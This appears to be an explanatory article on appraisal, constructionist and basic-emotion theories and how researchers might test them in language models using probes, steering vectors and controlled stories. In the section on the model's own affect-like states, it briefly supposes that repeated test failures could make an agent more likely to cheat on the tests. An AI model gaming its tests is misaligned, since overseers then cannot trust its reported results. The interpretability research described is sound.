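# Using appraisal, constructionist and basic-emotion theories to study affect in language models

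## Three theories of emotion and what can be measured in a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently about feelings and often correctly identify how a person feels. Their own output can also look frustrated or cheerful. Researchers who study this behaviour and the computations behind it take many of their questions from the psychology of emotion, which has three main families of theory. Appraisal theorists hold that emotions come from a person's evaluation of a situation. Constructionists hold that the brain makes emotions out of simpler feelings, using learned concepts. Basic-emotion theorists hold that evolution produced a small number of separate emotion systems. *Model affect* refers to emotion-like patterns in a language model's behaviour or internal states, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

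One example shows how the theories differ. Two students, Ana and Ben, learn that they failed the same exam with the same mark. Ana is angry and Ben is sad, and the mark alone cannot explain the difference.

### Appraisal theory

An appraisal is an evaluation of what a situation means for someone's goals, resources and standards. According to appraisal theory, Ana is angry because she holds the examiner responsible for taking half the questions from a chapter the lecturer had told the class to skip. Ben was ill for most of the term, blames nobody and thinks nothing can be done now. A classmate who never opened the book would probably feel guilty.

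Magda Arnold set out the modern version of appraisal theory in 1960. Reisenzein (2006) regards her as the pioneer of cognitive emotion theory after behaviourism, and gives Richard Lazarus most of the credit for making the approach popular. Bonard and Cortal (2024), in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, explain that the same kind of event can cause different emotions in different people, and quite different events can cause the same emotion, so something must come between event and emotion. In appraisal theory, this is the appraisal, which is fast, often unconscious and sometimes wrong. Lazarus gave each emotion a theme: a demeaning offence for anger, an irrevocable loss for sadness, imminent danger for fear.

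From the 1980s on, theorists broke such themes down into scales. Each scale, such as pleasantness or certainty, is called an appraisal dimension, and the values on all the scales together make an appraisal profile. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth ran an influential study of this kind in 1985, which they summarise in Ellsworth and Smith (1988), *From Appraisal to Emotion*. They asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate how they had seen each situation. The ratings yielded six dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, human agency (whether oneself or someone else was responsible) and situational control (whether people or circumstances controlled the situation). Almost every emotion had its own profile, although shame's was much like guilt's, and anger's much like contempt's. Pleasantness was the best dimension for telling the 15 emotions apart overall,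 but agency was the best for telling apart the unpleasant ones, which differed little in pleasantness.

Smith and Ellsworth then followed students through a real midterm exam in 1987. Most of them reported blends of two or more emotions. Anger was still associated with unpleasantness and with holding someone else responsible, but no longer with effort and certainty, as it had been when people recalled past anger. No student reported feeling particularly sad, so the example of Ben is only an illustration.

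In 1988 Ellsworth and Smith reversed the procedure. They asked 240 undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as one in which someone else was responsible, and then to rate what they had felt on scales from 1 to 9. Anger averaged 5.80 when another person was responsible or in control and 4.51 when the student was, while guilt averaged 2.97 and 5.00. Sadness averaged 6.91 when circumstances beyond anyone's control determined what happened and 5.50 when a person did. But the difference in sadness disappeared once Ellsworth and Smith controlled for the other appraisals, since the uncontrollable events were also more unpleasant, more important and involved more obstacles. Recalling an uncertain situation also did not produce the extra fear they had predicted. The evidence linking blame to anger is much stronger than the evidence linking circumstances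 to sadness.

Klaus Scherer's component process model adds a sequence to appraisal. As *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* describes it, a person first checks whether an event is relevant, then what it implies, then how well they can cope with it, and last what it means for their self-image and social norms. Ana first registers that her news is unexpected and matters to her, then that it blocks her degree and the examiner caused it, then that an appeal might succeed, and last that the exam broke a promise. Ben's checks match Ana's until the second step, which includes the event's cause.

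Appraisal theorists make the strong claim that appraisals cause emotions and the weak claim that appraisals describe them. If the strong claim is right, Ana's anger should fade once she is persuaded that she misheard the lecturer. The weak claim is only that being angry includes seeing someone as blameworthy, whichever comes first. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), a constructionist paper, accepts the weak claim but rejects the idea of dedicated appraisal mechanisms that trigger emotions. Recall studies cannot settle whether appraisals cause emotions, because an angry person who looks back may well look for somebody to blame.

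Experiments that change the appraisal provide better evidence. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (Zhan, Gu and Fang, 2026) cites a 2002 experiment by Kevin Ochsner and colleagues in which participants reinterpreted distressing photographs, for example by imagining that women crying outside a church were at a wedding rather than a funeral. The participants' negative feelings decreased even though the photographs stayed the same. This is good evidence that interpretation affects feelings, but weaker evidence for a special appraisal mechanism, since a constructionist can reply that the participants applied a different concept to the scene.

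### Constructionism

Constructionists begin with how Ana and Ben feel before either has a word for it. Ana's heart is pounding, and Ben feels heavy and slow. James Russell calls this simple feeling *core affect*. It has two properties, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). *Constructed emotions and superinformation* (Franco, 2020) repeats Russell's comparison of core affect to felt temperature. People can notice at any moment that they are warm, before they know why and without any theory of heat.

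An emotion requires a further step, in which the brain interprets core affect using stored experience. Lindquist and colleagues point out that a person may interpret a racing heart as a physical symptom, as a feeling of being wound up, or as fear or anger. The interpretation depends on the situation and the person's emotion concepts, meaning their general knowledge of an emotion's causes, expressions and consequences. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that people acquire these concepts from their own past and from other people. On this account, Ana has a concept of anger in which unfair treatment by someone in authority is a typical case, and the morning's events fit that concept. Words also play a large part. One angry person shouts, another goes silent and a third smiles, and Lindquist and colleagues think the word "anger" is what links such different instances.

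Lisa Feldman Barrett's version, which has its fullest statement in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016), adds prediction. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe a brain that does not wait for signals and then react. It draws on past experience to guess what is causing its sensations, and incoming signals correct the guess. The rule behind this is Bayes's theorem, here in simplified form:

$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{signals}) \propto P(\text{signals} \mid \text{cause}) \times P(\text{cause})$

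If Ana has met unfair examiners before, the guess "someone has wronged me" starts with a high probability, $P(\text{cause})$. Her pounding heart fits that guess, so she keeps it and experiences anger. She is therefore already using the concept when the bodily signals arrive, whereas in Arnold's theory the appraisal comes first and the bodily changes accompany what follows.

Some of the evidence comes from studies of misattributed arousal, in which people mistake the source of their agitation and seem to feel an emotion that fits the mistaken source. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that Barrett's emphasis on the body fits poorly with the evidence on older theories that also put bodily reactions first, and it bases emotion on rewards and punishers instead. The disagreement matters for language models because they have no bodily signals, such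 as a heartbeat, to sense.

### Basic-emotion theory

For Paul Ekman, Carroll Izard and Jaak Panksepp, anger and sadness are different kinds of state from the start. On their view, natural selection favoured a few inherited programmes, each suited to a recurring problem in our ancestors' lives, and the exam result set off one of them in Ana and another in Ben. Ekman worked from a list that goes back to Darwin (anger, fear, surprise, disgust, happiness and sadness) but left open how many basic emotions there are. His best-known evidence comes from showing photographs of facial expressions to people in New Guinea and other regions. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* reports that people there, including members of isolated communities, recognised all six emotions at rates well above chance. This supports shared expressions but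 leaves open whether a separate mechanism lies behind each one.

Izard argued that infants have a set of simple emotional reactions from birth, which develop with age into "emotion schemas" that combine feeling with thought. Ben's sadness, with its thoughts about a wasted term, would be a schema that developed from one of these reactions and still contains it. Panksepp studied other mammals and argued that humans share inherited circuits with them, including those for rage, fear and distress.

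Basic-emotion theory is weakest at explaining why Ana's programme was anger and Ben's was sadness. Its proponents hold that each emotion has its own kind of trigger and that learning shapes what counts as one. But Ana and Ben were responding to the same email, so the theory also needs some evaluation of the email, which is very like appraisal. Some appraisal theories also resemble basic-emotion theory. Lindquist and colleagues group them with it because they too assume built-in mechanisms that set off distinct emotions.

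### Common ground, and the limits of a two-dimensional map

Most theorists in all three camps agree that an emotion is a response to something that matters to the person, and that it is a process with several parts. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* lists five: appraisal, feeling, readiness to act, bodily change and expression. Bonard and Cortal argue that the theories differ mainly in focus, with basic-emotion theorists studying inherited bodily expressions, constructionists studying feelings and how people categorize them, and appraisal theorists studying what elicits an emotion and what it disposes people to do. That is plausible for a typical case of fear or anger, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement, which is whether the parts come as a fixed package for each emotion or the brain assembles them afresh each time.

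Researchers of every persuasion use valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation), which causes some confusion. Emotion words can be placed on a map with these two dimensions as its axes, where anger is unpleasant and activated, and sadness is less activated. The map is a useful description, but it doesn't explain how a person came to be in a given state, and it places very different states, such as anger and terror, close together. Johnny Fontaine, Scherer and Cristina Soriano compared emotion words across 23 languages and found that valence was by far the strongest of four dimensions. Yet *Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression*, which reports their result, describes a positive-negative split as far too coarse for languages with hundreds of emotion terms. Constructionists agree, because they treat core affect as an ingredient that concepts shape into particular emotions.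 A valence-arousal map recovered from a language model would therefore be compatible with all three theories.

### The dispute over the human brain

Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies published up to 2007 to test whether different emotions occur in different brain regions, as one might expect if anger and sadness are separate inherited systems. They tested the most popular pairings: fear with the amygdala, disgust with the insula, anger with the orbitofrontal cortex, and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex. Each region had to become more active whenever its emotion occurred (consistency) and for no other emotion (specificity). No region was specific, because every region that responded to one emotion category also responded to at least one other. The orbitofrontal cortex responded more consistently to disgust than to anger, although one of their analyses did tie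 its left side to experiences of anger. They concede that imaging is coarse in space and time, so it could have missed smaller or faster circuits.

Defenders of distinct emotions now mostly look for patterns spread across the brain rather than a single location for each emotion. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, analysed brain responses to 2,185 videos. They predicted dozens of emotions from the activity patterns, using a different combination of regions for each. Emotion categories predicted brain responses better than dimensions such as valence and arousal did.

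Constructionists have two replies. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study that had matched brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. The reanalysis made fewer assumptions about the structure of the data, did not recover the matches, and found large variation between individuals. *More than labels* used emotion words without trying to make anyone emotional. The resulting brain patterns closely resembled those that earlier studies had reported for felt emotion, though the experiment did not compare the two directly. Constructionists have the better case on whether each emotion has a single location in the brain. The case is still open for distributed patterns, partly because a pattern that distinguishes anger from sadness may reflect what a person knows about anger, whether or not they are angry.

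### How a language model works and how researchers look inside

The same ambiguity comes up with language models, even though researchers can record everything that happens inside them. A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first *pretrain* it on an enormous amount of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Angry people appear often in human writing, so keeping track of anger helps the network predict text, even though nobody explicitly teaches it about anger. For example, a network that keeps track of Ana blaming the examiner will better predict the email she writes next.

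A pretrained network can continue any text in any voice. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. They train it on example conversations between a user and an assistant, then have it generate its own answers, score them (with human raters, other models or automatic checks) and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This also shapes how the assistant describes itself. A model may write that it is delighted to help, or that it has no feelings, only because such answers scored well, so these statements are weak evidence on their own about whether it has emotions.

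The network turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer updates the list at every position, using information from that position and earlier ones. The list at a given layer and position is an *activation*. Activations change with every text, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

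A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose they have a thousand short stories, each rated for how pleasant the events are for the main character. They run the model on each story, save the activation $h$ at the last token, and find the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring $w \cdot h + b$ as close as possible to the ratings. If the formula also works for new stories, the activations contain information about pleasantness. But that information may just reflect wording, since unpleasant stories may contain more words like "funeral", so good studies include test stories that differ in meaning but hardly at all in wording. A probe can also pick up information that has no effect on what the model writes.

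*Steering* tests whether a direction in the space of activations helps to cause what a model writes. A researcher might take the average activation over stories about angry people and subtract the average over neutral stories. The difference, $v$, is a direction called an *emotion vector*. While the model is writing, the researcher replaces its activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and watches how the output changes. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text usually becomes incoherent. If the replies turn hostile, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction has a causal role. Even this result leaves some doubt about whether the vector makes the assistant respond as an angry person would or only makes anger a more likely topic.

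### Three things a study may target

Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, collected separate ratings of the emotions that characters show in 39 film scenes and the emotions that viewers feel, a distinction that brain-imaging studies rarely make. The two can differ, as when a smiling villain frightens the audience, and the corresponding brain patterns were partly separate. Research on language models needs a similar distinction, but with three categories instead of two.

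The easiest thing to study is the model's knowledge of emotions. Asked what people tend to feel when someone else causes their failure, a model can give the textbook answer, "anger". Good answers are evidence that the model has the emotion concept, but not evidence about any particular person's emotions or the model's own.

Inferring a person's emotion takes more than recognizing emotion words. For example, a user named Ben writes that his exam results are out and that he supposes he will cancel his summer plans. He uses no emotion words, so to reply well the model has to infer what the exam meant to him. If a probe finds "sadness" in the activations here, it is Ben's sadness rather than the model's.

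The hardest target to measure is an affect-like state of the model's own. For example, when tests fail for the twentieth time during a programming task, some internal state might represent the failures as a setback to the model's own task and change what it does next, for instance by making it more likely to cheat on the tests. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the term *functional emotion* for emotion-like expression and behaviour driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The model's own state could easily share its vectors with the other two targets, since pretraining gives the network one set of emotion concepts for fictional characters, users and the assistant. A researcher who finds the "despair" vector active therefore has to work out whose despair it represents. One way is to test a conversation in which the user is despairing but the assistant's own task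 is going well, and see which of the two the activation matches.

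## Turning each theory into predictions a model could fail

Psychologists built the three theories to explain people, so testing one on a language model requires a linking assumption. For example, a researcher might assume that a network trained on human writing organizes its knowledge of anger and guilt by the appraisals that appraisal theorists think produce those emotions. If a prediction fails, the theory or the linking assumption may be wrong, and the result is mainly evidence about the model.

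A prediction can concern the model's ratings (its answers when asked what someone would feel), its activations, or the effect of an intervention such as steering. The prediction tests a theory only if the researcher states beforehand which result would count as a failure. *Probing neurodynamics of experienced emotions*, a guide to brain imaging with films, puts the choice of theory at the start of a study, because the theory determines the material, the ratings to collect and the analysis. That choice can also bias the outcome. Westlin and colleagues warn that studies designed to find one pattern per emotion reinforce the assumption behind them. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a study designed to find variation. Participants reported how they felt when their heart activity changed sharply while they were not moving, and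 each recurring bodily pattern went with a variety of feelings and emotion words. A fair experiment on a model should be able to find either one pattern per emotion or this kind of variation.

### From each theory to a test

Appraisal theory converts most directly into predictions. If two emotions differ in one appraisal, changing only that appraisal in a story should replace one emotion with the other. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, lists such pairs: embarrassment, unlike guilt, needs an audience; shame concerns the whole self, while guilt concerns a particular act; and anger responds to a slight against oneself, indignation to the violation of a norm. On this account, a model with no representation of audiences could not tell guilt from embarrassment, however many other dimensions it had. Some of the pairs have weak support. Smith and Ellsworth, for example, found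 almost the same appraisal profile for guilt and shame. Blame is a safer appraisal to start with because the human evidence for it is better.

Constructionists predict that instances of the same emotion will vary. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that basic-emotion theorists attribute this variation to outside factors, such as cultural norms or people's efforts to control what they feel, while constructionists regard it as part of what an emotion is. A model could hardly fail a prediction of variation alone, since any noisy measurement varies. To support constructionism, the differences have to follow the context and carry over to new stories. They also have to concern the emotion, because a story about anger at a boss will differ from one about anger at a toddler in topic alone. Neutral stories about bosses and toddlers show how much of the difference is due to topic.

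For basic-emotion theory, it is hard to say what a separate mechanism for an emotion would look like. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* proposes that anger's signature in the brain may be spread over many areas. If so, anger need not sit in one layer of a language model either. The important test is whether a researcher can disable anger while fear and sadness keep working, and disable fear and sadness while anger keeps working. A separate emotion vector for anger is not enough evidence, because a model probably has separate vectors for violins and cellos too, and nobody would infer from those that it has a violin system.

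| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Does it separate the theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Ratings and activations differ clearly between pleasant and unpleasant situations | No clear difference | No, all three share it |
| Appraisal | Ratings: changing only who is to blame for a bad outcome moves the answer between guilt, anger and sadness | The same answer whoever is to blame | Hardly; the other two can accept it |
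| Appraisal | Activations: emotions with similar appraisal profiles have similar activations | Valence and arousal, or six basic emotions, explain the similarities just as well | Yes, from basic-emotion theory; constructionists can treat appraisals as part of emotion concepts |
| Appraisal | Intervention: adding "someone else is responsible" turns guilt into anger | The answer stays the same or only becomes more unpleasant | Partly; constructionists expect the effect to depend on concepts |
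| Constructionist | Activations: instances of one emotion differ widely, in ways that follow context | One pattern fits nearly every instance, and the rest is noise | Yes, from basic-emotion theory |
| Constructionist | Intervention: without the concept of anger, a wronged character's reaction becomes unspecific displeasure | The character still protests, accuses or retaliates as before | Yes, from both |
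| Basic emotion | Ratings: scores on six basic emotions are enough to identify finer ones such as disappointment | Event features identify them better | Yes, from appraisal theory |
| Basic emotion | Intervention: disabling anger spares fear and sadness, and the reverse | Whatever damages one damages the others equally | Yes, from constructionism; some appraisal theorists also expect separate mechanisms |

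The blame prediction does little to separate the theories, even though it is the one people most associate with appraisal theory. A constructionist also expects "anger" when someone is to blame, because blame is part of the ordinary concept of anger. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tested language models on short stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. It varied the outcome and appraisals such as fairness, and took the correct answers from appraisal theory. The models did moderately well, about 35–40% above chance. But when a model disagrees with the theory's answer, either the model or the theory may be wrong, so a researcher also needs people's answers to the same stories.

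Interventions are more informative. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found that a small model answered "anger" more often when they strengthened its internal signal for other people's responsibility, and "guilt" more often when they weakened it. Appraisal theory predicts this, but they concede that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model. Removing the concept of anger would be a sharper test, because appraisal theorists and constructionists expect different results. It is also difficult, since blame is part of that concept and may disappear with it. The researcher would have to show that the model can still answer plain questions about who was responsible.

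### A worked example: the failed code

Imagine an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task on its own using tools such as a code editor. It has to deliver a sales report by nine o'clock. Shortly before nine its code fails, the report is late and a customer complains. In the own-error version, the agent mixed up two column names. In the sabotage version, a colleague who wants the project to fail deleted a file. In the outage version, lightning cut the power to the data centre. The researcher gives a language model one version at a time and asks what the agent in the story would most likely feel. (Putting the model itself in the agent's place is a different experiment.)

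Appraisal theory predicts guilt for the agent's own error and anger for the sabotage. It also predicts sadness for the outage, but this is less certain because the human evidence linking circumstances to sadness is weak. If appraisals cause the emotion inside the model, information about who was responsible should appear in its activations no later than the emotion itself. Steering the outage story towards "the agent is responsible" should then produce guilt. The theory doesn't specify how strong each emotion will be or how blame combines with other appraisals. This matters here because sabotage is also intentional and may happen again. In a fourth version, the colleague deletes the file by accident, and so is still responsible but didn't act intentionally. If the anger disappears, intention mattered more than responsibility.

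Constructionists would expect much the same answers for a typical office, where the usual concepts of guilt and anger fit, but they would expect the answers to shift with context. A beginner who mixes up the columns in front of a customer may be mortified, while an expert who does it alone on a test system may only be annoyed. Constructionists can't predict the emotion without knowing the context and the concepts available, so three stories can hardly refute their theory. Dozens of versions of the own-error story could refute it if they varied the agent's experience, the audience and the stakes. The same pattern of guilt across all of them would count against constructionism.

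The researcher could also teach the model an invented emotion word for what someone feels when a well-meaning colleague causes harm. Theorists from all three traditions would expect the model to learn to use the word. Constructionists would also expect the new concept to change how the model continues stories that involve such colleagues but don't contain the word.

On the basic-emotion view, the sabotage triggers anger, and the outage triggers sadness if the agent has lost something it valued. The agent's own error is harder to classify because guilt is not one of Darwin's six emotions. Bonard and Cortal note that Ekman listed it as a further candidate, so guilt could have its own mechanism or be a blend, perhaps of sadness and fear. A proponent has to choose between these before seeing the data. The clearest prediction is that disabling whatever anger stories have in common should remove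 the agent's anger at the saboteur and leave its sadness about the outage intact. The theory leaves open how the model recognises a deleted file as a reason for anger.

On all three theories, the agent's situation is unpleasant in every version of the story, so a model that says so has not passed a useful test. People might well answer "frustrated" for all three versions, since the word fits each of them, so a model that does the same has not clearly failed appraisal theory's prediction. The story should describe the deleted file without using the word "sabotage", which often appears near words for anger. Even if the model's answers match people's perfectly, the match may come only from the human text it was trained on.

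### The human template

Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, used brain scans to compare three such accounts. They studied how people understand the emotions of others, so their design is a good template for testing what a language model has learned about emotion. They used 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions, that described an event and left the reader to infer the emotion. In one, an airline loses the luggage that Caitlin needs for a camping trip and refuses to compensate her. Online participants choosing among 20 emotion words picked the intended one 65% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

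Another 250 people rated the stories from 1 to 10 on three rival sets of scales: 38 event features from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally; six basic emotions; and valence and arousal alone. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) identified the emotions of new stories from the event features with 57% accuracy. It was reliably less accurate with either of the other sets, though still well above chance.

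Meanwhile 22 people read the stories in a brain scanner for 13 seconds each and then rated how intense the character's experience was. To compare the ratings with the scans, Skerry and Saxe used representational similarity analysis. For each set of scales, they calculated how far apart every pair of emotions was in its average ratings. They did the same for the patterns of brain activity, and checked whether the two lists of distances came in a similar order. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

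$\tau = \dfrac{C - D}{N}$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons between two distances. $C$ counts the comparisons in which the same distance is larger in both the ratings and the brain data, and $D$ counts those in which the order is reversed. A value of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 means no relationship. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so a set of 38 scales gets no automatic advantage over a set of two.

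The event features fitted best in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people think about other minds. In the upper part, tau averaged 0.08 for event features, 0.06 for valence and arousal and 0.05 for basic emotions. In the middle part, the values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. These values are small, as expected from noisy scans of individuals. When the participants' data were combined, tau for the event features rose to 0.28 and 0.21. Skerry and Saxe also tested the frequencies of the words in the stories, but tau was only 0.02 in both parts, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result. A shortened list of ten features did almost as well as all 38.

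This is good evidence that people's knowledge of others' emotions goes beyond valence and arousal. It is weaker evidence for appraisal theory over its rivals. Pleasantness was one of the 38 features, so the best-performing set included valence. Constructionists never claimed that valence and arousal were enough, and they can count event features as part of an emotion concept. Comparison with the basic-emotion scales tested whether finer emotions are mixtures of six basic ones, but not whether anger has its own mechanism. Skerry and Saxe add that a list of features cannot capture the order of events. Eating a whole cake and then swearing to keep to a diet feels different from swearing first and then eating it.

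Other descriptions have performed best in other studies, such as emotion categories in the video experiment by Horikawa and colleagues, which concerned felt emotions. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) found that the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex represents emotion concepts on a map of valence and arousal, whether faces or phrases convey them. In Skerry and Saxe's experiment, this was the only region in the network where event features did not perform best. The best description may therefore depend on the brain region, and perhaps on whether the emotion is felt or only understood.

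Most of the design carries over to a language model. Activations replace brain scans, and the researcher can repeat the comparison at every layer. The check on word frequencies becomes more important because text is the model's only source of information. The researcher can then use steering to test whether the best-fitting features affect the model's answers, which Skerry and Saxe's experiment had no equivalent way to do.

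### Can brain data decide between the theories?

Kragel, Sander and LaBar (2024), in *Can Brain Data Be Used to Arbitrate Among Emotion Theories?*, conclude that brain imaging cannot currently decide definitively among the theories. But they think it has become more useful since researchers began analysing patterns across many places in the brain at once instead of one place at a time.

The predictions are hard to test partly because they change. A signature of anger spread across the brain, for example, is harder to rule out than a single location. A 2022 study, *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, addressed this problem by setting eight predictions in advance that distinguished basic-emotion theory from constructionism. It scanned people while they experienced anger, sadness and happiness. The results favoured constructionism, because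 the brain activity differed mostly between individuals and had a common basis across the three emotions. Setting predictions in advance is the right way to compare the theories, although a proponent of basic emotions could still object to the choice of predictions.

A classifier trained on the labels "anger" and "fear" can use any difference between the two sets of examples to tell them apart, and some difference will almost always exist. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, ask whether such methods can discover true psychological categories, and compare them with methods that group the data without labels. Probes trained on emotion labels have the same weakness. If groups found without labels also match the emotion words, the case for separate categories is stronger.

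A narrow set of examples can also make fear look more uniform than it is. At a 2026 symposium reported on by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, one study evoked fear with first-person footage, such as a walk along the edge of a cliff, while others used varied film clips. Fifty stories about fear that a language model wrote to the same instructions can also make fear look too uniform.

The two sides also disagree about whether their theories compete. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, argue that basic-emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while constructionists ask what causes an emotion in the moment. A 2025 constructionist reply, *The theory of constructed emotion* (not Barrett's earlier paper with the same main title), called the theories "intrinsically irreconcilable". Experiments on language models should test particular claims,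 such as whether anger and fear have separable mechanisms, and can leave much of the argument about human evolution for later.

### Missing goals, bodies and evolved circuits

Appraisal theory assumes a creature with goals, the theory of constructed emotion assumes a body to regulate, and basic-emotion theory assumes evolved circuits. A language model may lack all three. This is a serious objection to using the theories to study any affect-like states of the model's own. It hardly matters when a study concerns the model's knowledge of emotions or its inferences about a user's emotions, because the goals, body and circuits are then a human's.

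Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the underlying difficulty as a specificity problem, that of deciding which features of a human state are essential to it and which are just the way humans happen to have it. Williams suspects the answer depends on why one asks. Someone who wants to predict whether an agent will cheat needs to find fewer of the human features than someone who wants to know whether it can suffer.

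Goals are the easiest of the three to replace. Appraisal requires a goal that the system evaluates events against and that guides what it does next, but the goal need not be inborn. Ana's anger was real even though passing an exam is not an inborn goal. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) points out that living things have needs and goals from the outset, while people typically impose goals on current AI systems later. This difference alone therefore doesn't rule out appraisal in AI systems.

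A researcher can test for this by keeping the event the same and reversing the goal. If the agent's task had been to find out whether the reporting code would crash, the same failure would be a success. If the internal state that supposedly represents a setback stays the same, it was responding to the word "failed" rather than to the agent's goal. If it reverses, the system may have the kind of goal-based evaluation that appraisal theory describes. A reversal would still not show that the setback is unpleasant for the system. Williams gives the example of a cool-headed chess player who tracks how the game is going without much pleasure or displeasure.

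A language model's lack of a body is a harder case. In Barrett's theory, the brain's predictions also prepare the body for what it will need, a process called allostasis. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) explains that feelings arise during this regulation. A language model has emotion concepts and can represent how pleasant a situation is, but that representation does not help regulate a living body.

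In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) do not think that emotion requires a body. They point to collective fear, in which a threatened group narrows its attention and decides faster although it has no single body. In their view, an emotion must involve interpreting a situation in context and then reorganising processing, for instance by temporarily shifting attention and motivation. They argue that the emotion vectors Anthropic found in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not meet this standard, partly because the model's computation has a fixed structure. But the fixed structure does not settle the question, because how much a model draws on each earlier word depends on its activations. Researchers can therefore measure whether an emotion vector narrows the model's attention.

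Zare takes the middle position that a model can have functional emotional organisation without a body, but needs continuity over time, a model of itself and some form of bodily regulation to have a lasting emotional character. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests that an artificial system might take over the body's jobs of setting priorities, regulating itself and valuing things according to context. An agent's remaining computing budget might be a crude substitute if the agent worked to keep it from running out and a low budget changed its choices across many different tasks. Without such a substitute, experiments on a language model can test constructionist claims about concepts and variability, but not the claim that emotions are made out of bodily regulation.

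Researchers can't use language models to test basic-emotion theory's claim that emotion circuits evolved, because natural selection did not shape the models' weights. A separate anger mechanism in a model would not be evidence that humans inherited one. Researchers can still test the claim that emotions have separate mechanisms, because training could also produce such mechanisms if they helped to predict text. They might look for the same few mechanisms in models from different developers, much as Ekman compared cultures. But developers train their models on much the same text, so no models are equivalent to the isolated communities he studied.

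## Choosing appraisal dimensions and writing scenarios

To test appraisal theory on a language model, a researcher needs a list of appraisals to measure and a set of stories in which those appraisals vary. Both choices limit what the study can find. A researcher who doesn't measure control, for example, will either attribute its effects to something else or miss them.

### Four lists of appraisals

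Smith and Ellsworth use only six dimensions, but these separate emotions that are about equally unpleasant. *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) reprints the average ratings from 1985, on scales where 0 is the average of the 15 emotions. Sadness and anger score almost the same for unpleasantness (0.87 and 0.85), but sadness scores 1.15 for situational control and anger scores −0.96, because sad people thought circumstances were in control and angry people thought a person was.

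Scherer's four steps (relevance, implications, coping, norms) contain 14 smaller checks. The university textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* describes the early checks as more primitive and universal, and the later ones as more cultural. Scherer also distinguishes intrinsic pleasantness from *goal conduciveness*, which is whether an event helps or obstructs what the person wants. Having a tooth drilled is unpleasant, but it serves the goal of keeping the tooth.

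In *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, Yeo and Ong (2024) drew their list of appraisals from the literature instead of a single theory. They reviewed 251 reports, found 47 appraisals and kept 24 that applied in more than one context and had enough studies behind them. They dropped "closeness", for example, because it was too specific to relationships. They wrote one question with a nine-point scale for each appraisal and sorted the questions into four groups of six, because it is hard for one person to keep 24 definitions in mind. They did not test statistically whether the 24 appraisals overlap, so researchers can select from the list, and the number 24 has no special meaning.

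Troiano and colleagues combined Scherer's checks with Smith and Ellsworth's dimensions to make crowd-enVENT, a collection of short accounts of emotional events. Its 21 items are statements such as "The event was caused by my own behavior", which people rate from 1 to 5. They judged statements safer than questions, which can prompt people to make up explanations for their behaviour afterwards. They left out certainty about what was happening because almost everyone in a pre-test gave it the same rating. People seldom write about events they did not understand. Tak and colleagues, who used the collection for their experiments on responsibility, report 23 variables and 6,800 texts, while Troiano and colleagues report 21 and 6,600. Anyone who reuses the collection should therefore state which items they used.

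| List | Size | Main advantage | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Ellsworth | 6 | Short, and known to separate most of 15 emotions | Goal conduciveness, norms, loss |
| Scherer's checks | 14 | Predicts an order; separates pleasantness from goals | Effort and attention as separate scales |
| Yeo and Ong | 24 | Broad, with a tested range of contexts and ready-made questions | Intention |
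| crowd-enVENT | 21 | Comes with thousands of rated texts | Intention, certainty, fairness, loss |

Neither of the two longest lists includes a question about whether someone acted on purpose. A researcher who wants to compare a colleague who sabotages a file with one who deletes it by accident has to add that question.

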